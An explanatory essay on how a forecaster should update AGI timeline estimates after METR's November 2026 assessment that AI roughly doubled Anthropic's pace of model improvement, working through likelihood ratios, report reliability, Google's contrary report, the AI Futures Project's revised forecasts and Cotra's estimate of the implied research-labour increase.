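On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Within a week, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027.

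The finding bears directly on model A, in which AI speeds up AI research. Forecasters could read METR's conclusion but not most of the evidence behind it, a difficulty that the invented examples did not have.

### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

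Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of capabilities. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent growth compared with earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

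METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

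The figure of 1.9 covers every cause of faster progress, so a forecaster interested in AI's contribution has to separate it. Progress is 0.9 above its earlier rate, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times. Other estimates of the total and of AI's share give different results:

| Total speed-up | If AI causes 50% of the increase | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
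| 1.4 times | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.8 times | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

### The fact and the report of it

Suppose that the forecaster with models A, B and C takes AGI to mean the SAR. She considers the following fact: by October 2026, AI alone had raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to at least 1.5 times its earlier rate. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are the ones she held before November:

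| Model | Probability of the fact | Weight in short | Weight in long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI speeds up research | 0.30 | 0.726 | 0.053 |
| B: inputs slow | 0.05 | 0.237 | 0.421 |
| C: missing ingredient | 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.526 |

The weighted average probability of the fact is 0.230 under the short hypothesis and 0.047 under the long one, so the likelihood ratio is 4.9. Comparing only A with C would have given a ratio of 15.

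But she has observed only METR's report of the fact, and there are several ways METR could have published much the same report if the fact were false.

Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. METR lists this possibility and also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum.

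A single large improvement could also look like a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above their predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, suggests that the jump may have come from training a larger model with more computing power, in which case progress could slow again. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. If AI caused 80% of that increase in growth, AI alone would have raised growth to almost exactly 1.5 times the earlier rate, which is the forecaster's threshold.

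The data do not fit a one-time jump followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued for this, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

There are also reasons to trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Its staff had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they were probably not looking for one. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

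METR has also been willing to contradict Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's own August report shows how much a published statement can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company publicly said AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was equally compatible with speedups of 1.97 and 1.3, which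 have very different implications for model A.

Suppose the forecaster thinks a report like METR's had a probability of 0.8 if the fact is true and 0.1 if it is false. The probability of the report under each hypothesis is then:

- short: 0.8 × 0.230 + 0.1 × 0.770 = 0.261
- long: 0.8 × 0.047 + 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.133

The ratio falls from 4.9 to 2.0. This calculation assumes that whether METR publishes such a report depends only on whether the fact is true.

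The new probability of AGI by 2030 also depends on the middle decade, under which the report had a probability of 0.177. Her probability for the short hypothesis rises from 34% to 46%. If she knew the fact for certain, it would rise to 60%.

She might worry that 0.8 is too high, because Anthropic could have refused to let METR in or blocked publication. But halving both figures, to 0.4 and 0.05, leaves the ratio unchanged. The report was eight times as probable if the fact is true as if it is false, so it cannot favour either hypothesis by more than 8 to 1, however strongly the fact itself would.

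### Which judgement matters more

The table below shows the ratio for different weights and false-report rates. The false-report rate is the probability of such a report if the fact is false. In the third column, the probability that model A leads to AGI after 2040 or never is 1% instead of 5%. In the last column, that probability is 20%, and A and B each lead to AGI by 2030 with a probability of 40%.

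| False-report rate | Original weights | Late AGI very unlikely under A | Models differ less about dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the fact is certain) | 4.9 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 3.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

At a false-report rate of 10%, the ratio stays between 1.4 and 2.1 under these changes to the weights. With the original weights, raising the false-report rate from 2% to 30% lowers the ratio from 3.5 to 1.3. The reliability of the report therefore matters more here than the weights do, unless the forecaster already trusts METR almost completely, in which case the weights matter a lot.

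Most people don't have a false-report rate in mind, but they can work one out from how strongly they believe the report. Before reading it, the forecaster gave the fact a probability of 13%, the average over her three models. At a false-report rate of 10%, the report raises this to 54%. If she is instead 80% sure of the fact after reading it, she is implicitly using a false-report rate of about 3%, and her likelihood ratio should be 3.1.

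Her estimate of 0.30 under model A is also suspect, because she chose it after the event. Ryan Greenblatt, who takes the research loop seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. If all three of her probabilities should have been a fifth as large (0.06, 0.01 and 0.004), the fact would still have a ratio of 4.9, since both averages shrink by the same factor, but the ratio for the report would fall to 1.2. When a fact is less probable under every model, a larger share of the reports of it are false, so a report of a very surprising fact can be weak evidence about AGI even if the fact itself would be strong evidence.

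Forecasters also have to count the report only once. The Associated Press covered it, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thought its central finding was significant, and many others wrote about what it meant for AGI. A forecaster who read five such articles still had one observation, because they all depended on the same eleven weeks of work.

Some of the finding was also not new. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He had already changed his views substantially, so he changed them only slightly in response to METR. For anyone who had already taken Anthropic's figure into account, METR's assessment was mainly evidence about whether that figure was right.

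### Google's contrary report

In October 2026, Google had reached a very different conclusion about its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

Both reports can be right, since they concern different companies that may use AI differently. But if AI can greatly speed up research at Anthropic, a rival with similar models should probably see some effect too. Suppose Google's report had a probability of 0.6 if the fact about Anthropic is true and 0.9 if it is false, whatever METR reported. Taking both reports into account lowers the probability of the fact from 54% to 44%, and the ratio from 2.0 to 1.7.

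On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark would exactly cancel the effect of Google's October report if it was 1.5 times as probable when the fact about Anthropic is true as when it isn't.

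That may give the remark too much weight. The News International explains recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI could do all of this at Google without speeding up the overall pace much, which is roughly what the October report describes. Kavukcuoglu also gave no number, so it is hard to tell whether he had changed his mind about the pace or was describing the same situation more favourably.

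### How the AI Futures Project updated

Less than three months before METR's finding, the AI Futures Project had published forecasts that the finding could test. These were distributions from its model of AI research, each based on one author's settings. The most aggressive, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave a probability of less than 4% to an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 times in November 2026, as Lifland and colleagues report.

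It would be easy to mistake this 4% for the likelihood of the speed-up under the short hypothesis. But the simulations behind it include runs in which the SAR arrives early and runs in which it arrives late. To calculate a likelihood, we would have to sort the runs by date first. Suppose there were 10,000 runs, and 400 of them had the speed-up. The two right-hand columns show different ways these 400 could be distributed:

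| When the SAR arrives | All runs | Speed-up mostly in early runs | Speed-up unrelated to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 6,000 | 348 (5.8%) | 240 (4%) |
| 2031–2040 | 2,500 | 46 (1.8%) | 100 (4%) |
| After 2040, or never | 1,500 | 6 (0.4%) | 60 (4%) |

The likelihood ratio would be 14.5 in the first case and exactly 1 in the second, although the overall probability is 4% in both. The first case is surely closer to the truth, since a large speed-up makes an early SAR more likely, but we can't work out how much closer from the 4% alone. Even after sorting, the results would apply to only one progress model, and the short and long hypotheses also include models in which progress depends on other things.

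The 4% does show that Kokotajlo's version of the model predicted the observation badly. The team responded by keeping only the simulation runs with an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026, and in these the median date for the SAR was February 2027. It then also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. This made the median date later, because AI's effect on research grew more slowly in the runs that met both conditions than in most runs that met the November condition alone.

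If the fact is certain, filtering is a correct way to update within one model. It removes the runs that the fact rules out and keeps the relative weights of the others. But METR's estimate could be wrong, so runs without the speed-up should keep some weight. The forecaster gives the report a probability of 0.8 if the speed-up is real and 0.1 if it isn't. With a starting probability of 4%, the probability that the speed-up is real would then be only 25%. With a false-report rate of 1% instead of 10%, it would be 77%. The team may have good reason to trust METR that much, but a filtered forecast depends heavily on that trust.

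The filter also keeps fewer than one run in 25, and those runs have unusual settings. If the model's structure is wrong, they may match November's speed-up by accident and give a poor forecast for 2027. Lifland and his colleagues considered this possibility and looked for reasons why their model had failed, but could not reach strong conclusions.

They also used simpler methods, most of which extend a recent trend:

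| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can handle | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid 2028 |
| Filtered model, using the November speed-up only | February 2027 |

After weighing all the results, every member of the team expected the SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most optimistic about the speed of progress, had previously given the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team named METR's report as the single most important source for the change.

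This is a much larger change than the forecaster's move from 34% to 46%, partly because she is unsure whether the speed-up is real. Another reason is that she still gives considerable weight to models B and C, whereas none of the methods in the table seems to allow for a missing ingredient that could stop the trend.

She has also treated model A as if all its versions made the same prediction. Suppose the fact had a probability of 0.40 under A's fast version and 0.05 under its slow version. Given how probable she finds each version, the fact would still have a probability of 0.30 under A as a whole. But the fast version rarely leads to late AGI, so the ratio for the fact would rise from 4.9 to 7.7, and the ratio for the report from 2.0 to 2.4. The AI Futures Model separates many more versions, so its users have good reason to update more than she does.

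### From a doubled pace to a tenfold increase in labour

Ajeya Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be making researchers far more than twice as fast.

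Cotra starts from the fact that progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the acceleration. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four, software would have to contribute three, so it would have to improve three times as fast. If software had already contributed two-thirds of progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Since both METR's estimate and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses a range of two to three times.

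Cotra assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important to software progress, so that its rate is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

With a fixed supply of computing power, making software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires more and more labour. Cotra thinks that after several months it may require about ten times as much labour as the original pace did, though she is very uncertain about this.

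Cotra compares a tenfold increase to a researcher who can read, think and type ten times as fast, as if they experienced ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a bigger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done. The speed-up could grow if AI continues to improve, and she writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

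The calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate, because it squares the required increase in software progress. METR said it would not be surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. If AI causes all of the acceleration, and software and training compute had contributed equally before, the required increase in labour is:

| Overall speed-up | Software progress | Research labour, before ideas get harder |
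|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

More computing power for experiments would also reduce the labour needed. If it had grown to twice its expected level, tripling software progress would take 4.5 times as much labour instead of nine. Tadepalli argued that computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also use its chips for experiments.

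Cotra finds some support for her figure in informal reports from Anthropic's staff that the company's internal models speed them up about twelvefold. These reports are weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic also admits that its eightfold rise in code output almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

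In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described even a fourfold speed-up as very unlikely. It defined a fourfold speed-up as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between employees keeping their AI tools and employees losing all AI assistance but working four hours for every hour that passes. It also said that its author would radically shorten his timelines if he became convinced of such a speed-up. Cotra's estimate for October is more than twice that speed-up, so a great deal would have had to change in six months.

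By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is also impossible if people still have to do more than a tenth of their old work at the old pace. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described signs that it might do so soon. AI could still help people with those parts, but a tenfold speed-up would require it to make nearly all of their work much faster.

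Cotra derived her conclusion from METR's estimate, so it isn't further evidence for a forecaster who has already updated on that estimate. It is useful for showing what model A should predict next. If AI's contribution is compounding, Anthropic's progress in 2027 should be well above twice its old rate. If most of the apparent acceleration came from the jump to Mythos, progress should fall back towards the old rate. Either result would be much stronger evidence than another estimate of the speed-up in October 2026, provided the benchmarks can still measure progress.
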